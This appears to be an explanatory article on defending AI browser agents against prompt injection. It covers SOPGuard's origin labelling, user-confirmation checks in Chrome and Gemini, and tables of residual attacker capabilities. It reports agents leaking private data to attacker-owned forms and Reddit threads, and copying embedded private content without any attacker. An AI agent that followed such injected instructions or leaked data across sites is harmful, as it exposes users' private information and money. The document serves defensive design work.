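An agent that may use only two sites can still leak data from one to the other. If a task involves the user's email and a booking site, a hostile booking page could contain a request for the contents of an email. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label when the model rewrites the information. Before the agent enters the information on a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user for permission.

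This design does not require the site to be honest. Its threat model includes hostile owners and commenters, and an intruder with full control of a page counts as its owner.

The researchers tested these attackers on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, by having the agent handle private data on one page and then visit a hostile one. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten injections, the private data ended up on attacker-owned Google Forms pages in 98% of runs and in Reddit threads in 20%. This fits the idea that owners have more power than commenters, but entering information is also normal on a form. With some other agents and models, the attacks through Reddit worked at least as often as those through Google Forms.

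Some leaks happened without an attacker. The researchers embedded a page containing private information in another page, then asked the agent to summarise the whole page in a text box. In every run, the agent copied some of the private information into the outer page. This supports Google's plan to keep unrelated embedded pages away from the model.

SOPGuard prevented every data transfer to another origin that the user had not approved in the benchmark, and made the browser about 2% to 6% slower. This result does not show how often real users would approve a harmful transfer. SOPGuard also allows transfers within a site, so a hostile comment might still get the agent to copy the user's private messages into a public reply on the same platform.

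### When the user has to confirm

Chrome requires the user's confirmation before its agent opens a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical information, and identifies these sites from a fixed list. It also requires confirmation before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model has no access to. The agent is supposed to pause for confirmation before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, but this partly depends on Chrome identifying the action as important.

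Google has added a similar check to its Gemini agent, which normally browses from Google's cloud. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an Action Safety Agent that compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact action proposed. It is designed to ask the user to confirm high-impact actions, even if they have chosen "Always allow" for the site. When the Gemini agent reaches a sign-in page, it hands control of the browser to the user.

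Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an attack from any kind of source, but only if the user can see what is wrong. A request to approve an unnamed click, like the one from Claude's Chrome extension in the buying attack, gives the user no information to judge it by. For the Porto booking, a useful request would include the hotel's name, the total price and the cancellation terms, so a user who wanted free cancellation could notice that the chosen room didn't offer it.

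A user asked to confirm just before a payment can still stop it, while a user asked at the start of the task is approving steps that neither they nor the agent has seen. But if the agent asks at every step, users may start approving without reading. This risk is particularly high for designs that need approval for every piece of free text or every transfer between sites. Google also says in its account that Gemini shouldn't interrupt the user during routine research.

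### What remains when the site is hostile

The first table shows what each design promises and what it depends on.

| Design | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Contributed text can't give the agent instructions | The owner is honest and every label is right |
| Fixed plan | The agent takes no action outside the program | The site and its functions are trustworthy |
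| Secure-CUA | Contributed text affects an action only as that step's program allows | The site's developer is honest and every label is right |
| Chrome's site limits | The agent acts only on approved origins | The gating function approves the right ones |
| Chrome's critic | No strict guarantee, but it can veto actions that don't fit the goal | The critic judges the action correctly |
| SOPGuard | No data moves to another origin without approval | The labels stay with the data and the user decides well |
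| User confirmation | Listed actions wait for the user | The system recognises the action and the user can spot the problem |

The second shows what each type of attacker could still do. Most of the researchers did not test hostile or breached sites, so the entries for those cases are inferred from how the designs work.

| Design | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-owned | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
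| Untrusted Content Masking | Cause false answers | Instruct the agent through the owner's text | The same, if the intruder can write in the owner's part |
| Fixed plan | Change values and choose between existing branches | Make functions behave falsely, or influence the plan through their descriptions | The same, if the intruder can change functions or descriptions |
| Secure-CUA | Cause false answers | Instruct the agent through the owner's text | The same, if the intruder can write in the owner's part |
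| Chrome's site limits | Misuse sites approved for the task | The same, if the hostile site gets approved | The same, and an honest site's address is likely to get approved |
| Chrome's critic | Steer choices that fit the user's goal | Present a fraud as part of the task | The same, at an address the user trusts |
| SOPGuard | Leak data within one site | Keep whatever the user meant to give the site | Keep what the user gives the site and misuse data already there |
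| User confirmation | Mislead the user about the quality of a choice | Show false details for the user to approve | Change a detail that the user can't check |

Designs that separate the site owner's text from other people's work best against injections in comments and reviews. They lose most of their value on a hostile site, because the attacker writes the text they treat as trusted. Chrome's site limits and SOPGuard offer weaker guarantees about what happens on the page, but they can still keep a hostile site from reaching data the agent got elsewhere. An agent could use both, masking text on sites with reliable labels and limiting data and actions everywhere.

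Even together, these designs could miss a changed bank account number on a supplier's breached website. Masking would show the number as the owner's text, and a fixed plan would pay whatever account the site returned. The critic would see the payment the user had requested. SOPGuard and the payment check would both prompt the user for approval, but the user would have no reason to refuse. The payment program would need an extra line of code that compares the number with the one used for the last invoice and stops the payment if they differ.
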